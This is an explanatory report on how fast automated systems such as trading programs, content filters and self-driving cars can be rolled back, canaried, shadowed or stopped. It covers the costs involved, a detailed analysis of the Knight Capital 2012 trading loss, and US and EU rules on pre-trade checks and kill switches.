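# Reversibility and deployment speed in AI systems that make fast decisions

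## What can be reversed in a fast automated system, and what it costs

Reversibility engineering is the practice of designing an automated system so that people can undo or contain a bad release, a bad decision or the effects of either. Its methods come mostly from ordinary web software. Engineers run a new version silently before anyone depends on it, give it to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. These methods all take time or computing power, usually both, and systems that must decide very quickly may not have enough to spare. Such systems include self-driving cars and the filters that judge posts, video and web traffic as they arrive. They also include algorithmic trading, in which programs place and cancel orders without a person approving each one.

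"Fast" has two meanings here. The first is the time a system has to make a single decision, its latency budget. *Quantifying high-frequency trading arms race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, used message data from the London market and found that races between traders most commonly last 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Cloudflare, which filters traffic to other people's websites, runs a module that scores each request for signs of a bot. Cloudflare (2023) reported that the module takes a median of 309 microseconds, and 813 at the 99th percentile. A car has a fraction of a second, and a filter for written posts may have a few seconds.

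The other speed is how long a new version takes to reach everyone. Every few minutes, Cloudflare refreshes the data file that its bot model reads and publishes it to the whole network. A change to the way a large service stores its data can take days, and a rebuilt machine-learning model can take months. The two speeds are nearly independent, so a trading program that reacts in microseconds may run unchanged for a month.

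Keeping an old version ready adds no delay to a decision. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, describes blue/green deployment, in which the operator maintains two complete copies of a system, one serving traffic and one standing by, and rolls back by changing the router that directs traffic to them. This takes twice the machines but doesn't delay requests. A check on the critical path does add delay, because the decision cannot take effect until the check finishes. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, explains that a service that waits for a reply inherits the delays of whatever it is waiting for, while a service that sends the call and carries on does not. Logging and later review can therefore happen off the critical path, but getting a second opinion before a trade delays the trade.

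How much a check's delay matters depends on how quickly the system must act. Correa (2025), in *How to Scale your Machine Learning Dragon!*, described a Cloudflare system that detects attacks in under 500 microseconds at 84 million requests a second. Nobody loading a web page would notice a 500-microsecond delay, but it is at least fifty times as long as the typical trading race.

### Release, decision and consequence

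An operator may want to undo a release, a single decision, or the consequence of that decision. Undoing one guarantees little about whether the others can be undone.

Suppose a trading firm installs a faulty program at nine o'clock and returns to the old one at ten. It has completely reversed the release, but the trades made in that hour still stand, and the firm has still lost money on them. The emergency stop required by law would not have undone those trades either. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the UK's trading rules, requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately, which does not cover completed trades.

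Suppose a filter wrongly hides a post about a closed road. A moderator can reverse the decision with one click, but the drivers who needed the warning that morning have already sat in traffic. The faulty filter may also have to stay in service for a while if the old version cannot read the data the new one has stored.

A self-driving car that misses its turn is an example of the remaining combination. Nobody can take back the decision or will replace the car's software mid-journey, but the car drives round the block and the passenger loses two minutes. If the car had hit a cyclist, no reversal at any level would have repaired the harm.

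In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. They studied AI agents that change files, databases and public information, but the conditions also apply to fast automated systems. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A software release can usually meet the first two conditions. It fails the third as soon as the new version has done anything in public, because readers may remember a deleted message and copies of a deleted video may survive.

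When restoration fails, the actor can still compensate, which leaves a limited difference that the actor accepts. Selling shares bought by mistake is compensation, and strictly speaking so is the drive round the block. Who accepts the difference matters, because the operator of a fast system is often not the person who bears it.

Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy wiped out edits that someone else had made in the meantime, and deleting a newly created database table could erase a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. A system that makes thousands of decisions a second quickly accumulates later work that a reversal could erase.

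*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws a practical rule from this sort of case. Undo should be described in terms of the consequences it can reverse, and the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence should be required before taking it. The rule is sensible but difficult to apply in fast systems, because gathering evidence before each action delays the action when there is little time to spare. The alternative is to gather the evidence before the version goes into general use.

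### The methods and their costs

In shadow mode, a new version runs on real inputs but its outputs have no effect. In one form, which Google's chapter calls traffic teeing, engineers copy live traffic to the new version and discard its responses. This protects users from the new version's mistakes, but the operator pays for the extra computing. Because the outputs have no effect, engineers can't learn how customers, other traders or other drivers would have reacted to them. The two versions can also interfere with each other. If they share a cache (a store of recent answers), the copied traffic makes the cache look more effective than it is, which distorts measurements of the new version's speed.

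In a canary release, a small share of users, vehicles or traffic gets the new version before the rest. In Google's worked example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests raises the overall error rate to only 1% if it is released to 5% of traffic. This slows deployment, because a canary has to run long enough to represent the whole service, including busy hours. A team that releases daily cannot run one canary for a week. Results from a small canary are also easy to misread, since a 1% error rate can look like normal variation unless engineers chart the two versions separately.

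Rollback returns a running system to an earlier version, which is simple when the newer version has left nothing behind. Kennelly (2024), in *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, distinguishes data "in flight", which one server sends and another decodes at once, from data "at rest" on a disk, which must stay readable for as long as anyone needs it. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes a typical way for rollback to fail, in which a new version compresses the data it saves and the old version cannot decompress it. Amazon avoids this by splitting the change in two. The team first updates all servers to read the new format while still writing the old one, waits, usually for a few days, and then switches them to writing the new format. The wait is necessary because the team can safely roll back either half alone but not both together. Quick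 rollback therefore requires a slower release beforehand, and the old version must also be safe to run. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, the old version was not safe, and rolling back made the loss worse.

A hotfix is a corrected version that engineers release outside the normal schedule instead of rolling back. It suits cases where the old version is also unsafe or can no longer read the data, but the fault persists while engineers find it, correct it and test the correction in a hurry. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, say that building a whole new machine-learning model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that even changing a model's standing instructions or redoing some of its fine-tuning (a last round of training) may take days or weeks, including testing.

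A fallback is a simpler behaviour that the system switches to when it cannot proceed normally. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist for machine-learning systems, gives the example of replacing a misbehaving model with a strong heuristic. Fallbacks are risky because they almost never run. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site showed shipping speeds from a cache, and if the cache failed, each web server would query the main database directly. That worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, whereas losing only the shipping speeds would have been a nuisance. Amazon's engineers now mostly avoid fallbacks, and where they need one, they run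 it as often as possible in production.

A kill switch immediately stops a system from acting, and nothing else on this list works as quickly. ESMA (2017), the European Union's markets regulator, describes the version for trading firms as an emergency measure to cancel any or all outstanding orders. A kill switch stops good decisions along with bad ones, so it suits systems that can safely do nothing. That excludes a car on a motorway, which has to keep steering. A trading program can stop sending orders, though the firm keeps whatever it has already bought.

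### Three calculations

The harm a fault does before anyone reverses it is roughly

harm = decision rate × share wrong × harm per wrong decision × (time to detect + time to act)

A hypothetical filter makes 1,000 decisions a second. A bad release makes 1% of them wrong, each wrong decision costs 2 cents, and the operator needs two minutes to notice and eight to roll back. In those ten minutes the filter makes 600,000 decisions, 6,000 of them wrong, at a cost of $120. At 100,000 decisions a second, the same ten minutes cost $12,000. To keep the cost at $120, the operator would have to notice and roll back within six seconds, which no person can do. Releasing the new version to only 1% of traffic would also keep the cost at $120, and the operator would still have the full ten minutes.

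*The Calculus of Service Availability* is built on this trade-off between a fault's scope and its duration. The article takes a service that may be down for 53 minutes a year, allots 26 of them to failures in other services it depends on, and arrives at 17 minutes to deal with each full outage: two to raise the alarm, five for an engineer to start looking, and ten to fix the problem. Automation can shorten this, but only for faults that somebody foresaw. Under the Australian government's guidance on AI systems, *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, agencies should accordingly automate rollback for critical failures defined in advance and leave the rest to human judgement. The formula is also much less suited to crashes than to two-cent errors, because it uses an average harm per wrong decision.

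Canaries have difficulty detecting faults. If the exposure, *E*, is the amount of operation in which a fault could appear, and the fault occurs at a rate *r* per unit of exposure, the expected number of sightings is *rE*. If sightings are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rE*). For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, e^(−*rE*) has to fall to 0.05, which requires *rE* to be about 3 and therefore an exposure of about 3/*r*.

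A canary for a web filter can often gather enough data quickly. If a fault strikes one request in a million, the canary needs 3 million requests, which takes five minutes with 1% of the traffic on a service that handles a million requests a second. Cars take much longer. A fault that appears once in 10,000 vehicle-days needs 30,000 vehicle-days, which a canary of 100 cars takes 300 days to accumulate. For the worst outcomes, this kind of testing is impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

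This assumes that the canary resembles the rest of the fleet and that someone recognises the fault when it happens. A fault that occurs only in snow will not appear in summer, however many cars are driving. A canary also reveals a fault only once it has affected someone, which is tolerable when a page fails to load but much less so when a car crashes.

Shadow mode avoids that last problem but requires more computing. Scoring a share of traffic in shadow adds about that share of the decision model's computing cost. If the model costs $100,000 a month to run, shadowing 10% of traffic adds about $10,000, and shadowing all of it doubles the bill. Cloudflare has reported running several models in shadow mode on every request, at an average of 46 million requests a second. The system also has to extract and prepare the model's inputs, and if the shadow models can share those inputs, the whole system's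 costs rise by a smaller proportion than the model's.

### Two positions

Murphy and Underwood argue that reversibility and speed conflict in machine learning systems in general. A model's behaviour depends on what its users do, which changes over time, so a canary that runs long enough to give solid evidence "ends up interfering with your rollout schedule". Several models often run at once and influence each other, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison. When something goes wrong, it is hard to know whether to revert the model, the data or the program that serves them.

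The opposing view is that good engineering removes most of the conflict. Google's chapter argues that small, frequent releases are easier to roll back and get fixes to users sooner, though it grants that speed of release and reliability are "often treated as opposing goals". Kennelly starts from a strong presumption that most software decisions are easy to reverse. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the approach on a platform that makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Over 75% of the platform's critical live uses go through shadow testing, new models start on a small share of traffic, and the platform rolls them back automatically if errors or delays pass a threshold. Uber says it added these safeguards "without slowing delivery velocity". Engineering can also reduce delay on the critical path, as when Cloudflare cut the median time to fetch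 its models' inputs from 532 microseconds to 9.

Neither side has measured exactly what they disagree about. Uber reports that faults which once lingered for days now surface within hours, but it gives no release times from before and after. Murphy and Underwood argue largely from experience, although they cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their models' performance in production. This matters because a rollback cannot begin until someone notices a fault. Surveys on whether software teams that release faster also recover faster are relevant to releases, but barely to decisions made in microseconds.

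Documented failures are a better test of whether speed and reversibility conflict. If the conflict is real, even operators with good tools should have faced a bad choice, such as delaying an urgent update for a canary release or sending it everywhere untested. If engineering removes most of the conflict, the worst losses should have happened because operators left out safeguards that would have taken little time.

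## Knight Capital, 2012: a rollback that made the loss worse

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its systems kept sending orders that no customer had asked for. Knight's engineers tried a rollback while the orders were still going out, and the rollback spread the fault to more machines. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

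The system, called SMARS, was an order router. It took in a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges, depending on how many shares were available there. SMARS followed rules written by programmers and did not use a learned model. The incident is still the clearest public record of an attempted reversal at trading speed, because the regulator documented which code was on which server and what happened to the release, the rollback and the trades. Learned models run inside the same kind of ordinary code, so a firm that used one could repeat every step of the failure.

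### The code left on the servers

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the parent order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing called it.

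In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to open a trading programme for small investors' orders. The SEC approved it on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the programme, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code marked eligible orders by reusing a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" assigned an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

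Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on Friday 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Knight installed the new code in stages, which resembled a canary release but could reveal very little. The programme had not opened, so no eligible orders could set the flag and trigger this fault. On 1 August the flag came into use on all eight servers at once.

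Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before it lost any money. Some eligible orders were for pre-market trading, and from 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the faulty code. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them.

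### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers already had their shares, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. The SEC's announcement of the case also put the number of orders sent at more than 4 million. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

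Averaged over 2,700 seconds, this is about 1,500 orders and $170,000 of loss per second. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, put the loss at $10 million a minute. The loss did not build up evenly, and part of it came later. Knight announced a $440 million loss the next day, after selling the shares it had bought by accident. Its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%. It then had to exit its positions without those orders supporting prices.

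Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and gave inaccurate reports when heavy trading made it lag. Staff spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what to do.

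### Rolling back to the wrong version

Knight's staff searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse. It did not report when the rollback happened or count the trades that followed separately, so we can't calculate from the record how much of the $460 million loss the rollback added.

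In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that a team in trouble after a release went back to the last version that worked. The rollback was probably unsurprising, because the trouble started just after the new code went in and the staff did not know that the fault was in the old code.

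A rollback is safe only if the old version is still valid for the inputs it will now receive. Power Peg had been harmless on the servers for nine years because no order activated it. When Knight restored the old code, the servers were still receiving the new programme's orders, which carried the flag that activated Power Peg. To return to the earlier state, Knight would also have had to block those orders or remove the flag from them.

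This is a worse version of the problem that AWS avoids by changing data formats in two steps. An old program that cannot decompress a file produces an error, but Knight's old program read the flag and interpreted it as a different instruction. The two-step method would have worked here too. Knight could have removed Power Peg from all eight servers, confirmed that it was gone, and only then started using the flag. A new flag would have been simpler still, because the old code would not have responded to it.

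### Cancelling the trades

Even a perfect rollback would have left Knight with the trades it had already made. US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", which NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* defines as one with an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the stock. In practice, exchanges apply this test mostly to the price. Knight hadn't intended to make any of these trades, but it made most of them at prices fairly close to the market's.

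NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the day's opening price. The exchange's notice, quoted by NPR (2012), covered the period from 9:30 to 10:15. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists a cut-off of $3.22 for China Cord Blood, which implies an opening price of about $2.48 and means that Knight would have had to keep any shares it bought at $3.21.

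The 30% threshold dates from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for pennies. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reported that exchanges decided that afternoon to cancel trades priced at least 60% away from the last price before the plunge. The following month, a filing in the Federal Register (2010) proposed a fixed 30% threshold for events affecting many stocks, so that exchanges would not have to pick a number during a crisis. The SEC approved new rules on a trial basis that September.

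Over the weekend after the incident, Knight asked the SEC for an exception, and the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Joyce, said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility: "This was an error, by any definition this was an error." By then Knight needed outside money to survive, and a group of financial firms provided it at $1.50 a share.

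Markets limit cancellation because every trade has someone on the other side. Suppose a fund sold shares to Knight at ten o'clock and spent the money on a different stock five minutes later. If the exchange cancels the first trade, the fund owns both stocks and has to find the money for the second. This violates Waghmare and Sufi's third condition for exact restoration, that no outsider has acted on the changed state. Knight's trades violated it millions of times. Generous cancellation would also reward the firm that made the mistake, which could keep its profitable errors and ask to cancel the rest. And if traders doubted that their trades would stand, they might stop trading during a disturbance, when their trading is most needed.

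NYSE's rules provide for events so large that "immediate finality" is necessary, and they bar appeals against rulings made jointly with other markets. SEC chair Mary Schapiro, in a statement included in the law firm CMS's news item *SEC* (2012), credited clear cancellation rules with giving the market certainty that day. The same rules also made it certain that Knight would bear a large loss.

### The cancellation rules in 2026

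The rules have since become stricter. Exchanges' systems must now prevent trades outside price bands, which are upper and lower limits around a stock's recent price. Under a change that took effect in October 2022, a trade inside the bands during regular hours generally stands. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) lists the exceptions, which include stocks that have no bands, certain failures of the exchange's own systems, and some cases where the reference price was wrong, but not a fault in a trading firm's own software.

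NYSE did cancel trades after its own mistake, a failure to hold opening auctions in some stocks. The exchange said some trades had gone through before the price bands were in place, Markets Media reported. A firm has 30 minutes from a trade to request a review, so in an incident as long as Knight's, the deadline for the first trades would pass before the last trades had happened.

The rules differ slightly for overnight trading, which major US exchanges scheduled to begin late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the overnight price bands at 20% for most shares, with a minimum width in dollars for low-priced ones. The automatic pause that applies during the day, when a stock stays stuck at a band for 15 seconds,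 does not apply at night, although the exchange that lists the stock can still halt trading in it. Nasdaq will also apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades at night, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

Exchanges have moved from undoing trades at absurd prices towards preventing them. Prevention would not have rescued Knight, whose main problem was an enormous number of trades at believable prices. Under the current rules, Knight would probably have had even fewer trades that could be cancelled.

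### Which safeguard would have stopped it

Allspaw distrusts this kind of exercise. He argues that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that listing what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Nobody outside Knight knows, for instance, what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code. That is a good reason to be careful about blame, but the SEC's figures still allow a rough estimate of how much each safeguard would have saved.

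A canary release would have helped only if Knight had staged the orders as well as the code. If Knight had sent the first flagged orders to a single server, it would have had a seven in eight chance of picking a correctly updated one and finding nothing wrong. Limiting the number of flagged orders would have been better. The 212 orders cost about $2.2 million each on average, so a canary of 1%, or two orders, might have cost about $4 million over the same 45 minutes. That is a much smaller loss, but Power Peg would still have run until someone stopped it.

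A kill switch would have stopped the orders as soon as somebody used it. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $10 million if someone had used it after one minute, and about $50 million after five. The actual losses might well have been lower, since only one server was faulty at first. Deciding to use the switch would have been harder than building it into the system. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, but they could have sent their orders elsewhere, as Knight told its market-making clients to do for listed stocks that same morning.

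An automatic position limit would have been far quicker. Knight had already set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's final positions, long and short together, came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second of the incident. At that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second, or in about eight seconds if the early pace was only a tenth of the average. The final loss was roughly 7% of the positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000, plus somewhat more from orders already on their way. A limit that tight might also have halted trading on ordinary days, because the account held trades of several kinds, so Knight might have had to raise it. Even a $50 million limit would have been reached in about 20 seconds at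 the average pace.

The SEC also pointed to a more specific check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Each customer order produced an average of seven trades a second, so a small order would probably have exceeded its proper size within seconds. Both this check and the position limit can run off the critical path, in a separate program that keeps the totals and cuts the connection when either check fails.

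Knight was capable of taking these precautions. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly traded on test data, and it added controls to that one system without reviewing the others. The SEC's market access rule already required firms to have automatic limits, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it and other rules. The simplest precaution the SEC named was a second check of the installation on eight servers.

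## Trading rules that require limits, staged starts and stop controls

The law requires trading firms in the United States and the European Union to check every order before it reaches an exchange. EU firms must also start new algorithms under preset limits and be able to stop them immediately. The check before each order is the most contentious of these duties because it delays the order, and traders can lose money over a delay of a few microseconds.

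### What a microsecond is worth

Latency arbitrage is profiting from out-of-date prices. For example, a trader has offered shares at £10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth £10.02. The trader wants to cancel the offer, and other fast traders want to buy before that happens. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if only by a microsecond.

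Ordinary market data doesn't show these races because it leaves out failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), whose working paper on London trading supplied the earlier figure of 5 to 10 microseconds, instead used the messages between firms and the exchange. These included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers could see losers as well as winners. NBER's summary of the paper, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, gives the sample as 2.2 billion messages covering every FTSE 350 stock over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

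Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 stock, and these races made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. They estimate that the races add about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They call this a tax because traders who post prices charge everyone slightly more to cover their losses in races. Across the world's stock markets, the tax would come to about $5 billion a year.

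The data is more than ten years old, and races may well be shorter now. In any case, a firm cares mainly about its delay relative to its rivals'. A firm that alone added a ten-microsecond check would lose many races it now wins, but if every firm's orders took ten microseconds longer, the same firms would win. Each firm therefore has a reason to skip checks it might gladly accept if everyone had to run them, which is a good argument for making the checks compulsory.

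### Checking each order

The SEC adopted the American requirement, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 and explained it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. Until then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. The SEC cited an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of US stock trading. In the SEC's example of the danger, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

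Under the rule, a broker's system must automatically reject orders that are too large, too far from the current price, or apparent duplicates. For instance, it would catch the error if someone meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but typed 2 shares at $2,000. These checks are fast because they compare one order with a few stored numbers.

The system must also reject orders that would take a customer past a credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital. This is harder because it requires a running total. The SEC decided that the total should include orders still waiting to trade, since a firm can build up a dangerous position before it receives the first reports of completed trades. But some strategies cancel most of their orders, and counting those in full would greatly overstate the risk, so firms may discount waiting orders if they have a reasonable model of how many will trade.

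A broker connected to five exchanges could keep one shared total, but it would then have to check every order against that total. The SEC allows a simpler arrangement, in which the broker splits a $1 million limit into five limits of $200,000, one for each exchange. The broker can then check each order using only the total for that exchange. But it can't move unused credit between exchanges, so a customer who trades on only one of them gets a fifth of the full limit.

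The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018. Article 15 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also limits how many times a strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system disables the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance and not law, explains how firms should apply these limits. When an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, the firm should check each small order and also compare their running total with the original order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, as Knight's did. Firms must also have hard blocks, which no trader can lift alone. ESMA distinguishes these from soft blocks, which warn a trader and can be overridden.

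### What the checks cost

Published figures for the delay vary widely. An undated trade article, Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access*, put the industry average for pre-trade checks at about 125 microseconds, compared with 450 for the network connection and 85 for the exchange's gateway. A 125-microsecond check takes more than twelve times as long as a typical London race. However, on the day the SEC adopted its rule, Lime Brokerage (2010), which sells fast market access, advertised a full set of checks in under 10 microseconds. Markets Media later reported that firms were moving the checks onto FPGAs, chips that engineers can configure for one task, where the checks took only nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

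These numbers come from vendors and the trade press, and they may not describe the same set of checks. A large fall in the delay is still plausible, because comparing an order with a stored limit is simple arithmetic that a chip can do while the order passes through.

Before the SEC adopted the rule, firms and lawyers warned that it would delay orders. A committee of the American Bar Association wrote that sending orders through a broker's risk system would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless and put those firms out of business. Others expected the rule to drive out small firms and make shares harder to trade. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades and checking the total periodically during the day or after the close. Wedbush, another broker, pointed out that if every order went through the same filters, nobody would gain speed by avoiding them.

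The SEC agreed that the rule would probably add delay, reduce trading and raise costs, and might cause some small brokers to merge. It decided that preventing unchecked access justified these effects. It also insisted that the financial checks happen before an order is sent, since a check after the trade can't prevent it.

The SEC estimated that the technology would cost an average broker $51,000 to set up and $47,300 a year to maintain, but brokers who wrote to it gave figures of up to $2 million a year. Both estimates may be right, because the SEC's average included many brokers that already had most of the controls.

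Firms still faced pressure to trim their checks after the rule. The Chicago Fed (2012), one of the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve, interviewed people across the industry and found that some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, which gave them a reason to check less strictly. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time, according to The Trade's *Fed fears increase in runaway algos*. Firms can't gain an advantage by skipping a compulsory check, but they can still gain one by making it simpler. For this reason, Hildyard, an industry commentator quoted by Markets Media, doubted that the controls could "ever truly be effective".

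### Starting with small limits

EU law also slows releases. Article 7 of the 2017 regulation requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from the one they trade in. Article 8 requires a firm to set limits before an algorithm goes live on the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues it can send orders to.

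This is in effect a canary release required by law, except that Article 8 limits orders and positions rather than the share of users or traffic. A firm can therefore estimate before it starts how much it could lose.

The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that they introduced algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely. When moving an established algorithm to a new market, many firms reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one.

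In 2012, by contrast, a few firms told the Chicago researchers that they could tweak old code and have a new strategy trading within minutes, according to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012). The two studies covered different countries and firms, so they don't prove that the rules caused the change. The FCA also relied heavily on firms' self-assessments and published no figures on how long the phased starts took or what they cost in lost trading. It found that some firms had no documented deployment procedure, and it disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two firms to attest formally that they would make progress.

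Faults take longer to appear under a tight order limit. If a fault affects one order in 100,000, a firm needs about 300,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1,000 orders a second that takes five minutes, but under a limit of 10,000 orders a day it takes a month.

### Why simulated trading is weak evidence

Simulation and running an algorithm in shadow mode on live prices are both good ways to find crashes, badly formed orders and orders that would break a limit. They are much worse at showing whether the algorithm will make money or disturb the market, so firms still need some of this wait to find out.

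One difficulty is working out which simulated orders would have traded. Many exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. Suppose a simulated order to buy 100 shares at £10.00 joins a queue behind 5,000 real shares, and 3,000 shares then trade at that price. The simulated order would still be waiting, but a crude simulator that counts any trade at £10.00 as a success would record a purchase. A better simulator tracks the queue, but it may have to estimate how many orders ahead of the simulated one would have been cancelled.

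These errors tend to make the algorithm look better than it is. A real order to buy is most likely to trade when many people want to sell, which is often just before the price falls. A crude simulator also fills the algorithm's buy orders just before the price rises, when a real order would probably have stayed in the queue. Races are even harder to simulate, because the record shows who won without the new algorithm, and nobody can be sure whether the algorithm's message would have arrived five microseconds earlier.

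Simulated orders also fail to move prices. A real order to buy 100,000 shares uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more, but in a simulation based on recorded prices, the order has no effect on the next price. In a real market, an algorithm that buys when prices rise could push the price up with its own purchases and then buy more in response. That loop can't start in shadow mode, so the algorithm could run there for a year without revealing the fault.

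Stress tests that replay old crises also leave out the market's reaction to the algorithm's orders. Prices fall exactly as they did before, however much the algorithm sells. Invented scenarios can include a reaction, but only one that the designers thought of. The FCA found that some firms replayed past crises, others invented scenarios, and some did both, while a few tested too narrow a range.

Pilot trades provide some of the missing evidence, since their orders join real queues and compete on speed with other firms' orders. But a trade small enough to be safe is usually too small to move the price. A firm finds out how its algorithm affects the market only as it raises the limits, so it makes sense to raise them in several steps.

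### Alerts and kill switches

Because limits will not catch every fault, Article 16 of the regulation also requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it in real time. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

At the rate in the SEC's example, a faulty program would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in the five seconds before an alert was due, and someone would still have to read the alert and decide what to do. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for the checks on each order. It is more useful for faults that build up gradually or that consist of many orders that each look normal.

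Article 12 requires firms to have a kill switch, or "kill functionality", for cancelling unexecuted orders. It also requires them to be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This matters in practice because people hesitate to stop everything when they don't know where the fault is.

Stopping everything can also create a new risk. A firm might have just bought £1 million of shares and have orders waiting to sell matching futures, which would offset most of its loss if the market fell. If it cancels all its orders, it still owns the shares but has lost that protection. If a firm has agreed to keep posting prices, stopping everything also withdraws those prices, possibly when other traders most need them.

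The ESMA briefing describes how a firm can stop an algorithm in one instrument or market, or for one client, before withdrawing it entirely or using the kill switch. Firms that use another company's software should be able to suspend it without asking that company. Firms can arrange both more easily before an incident than during one.

ESMA wrote the briefing after a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls. The review followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but the way they set and managed them varied and was "not always robust".

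### Strategies that learn

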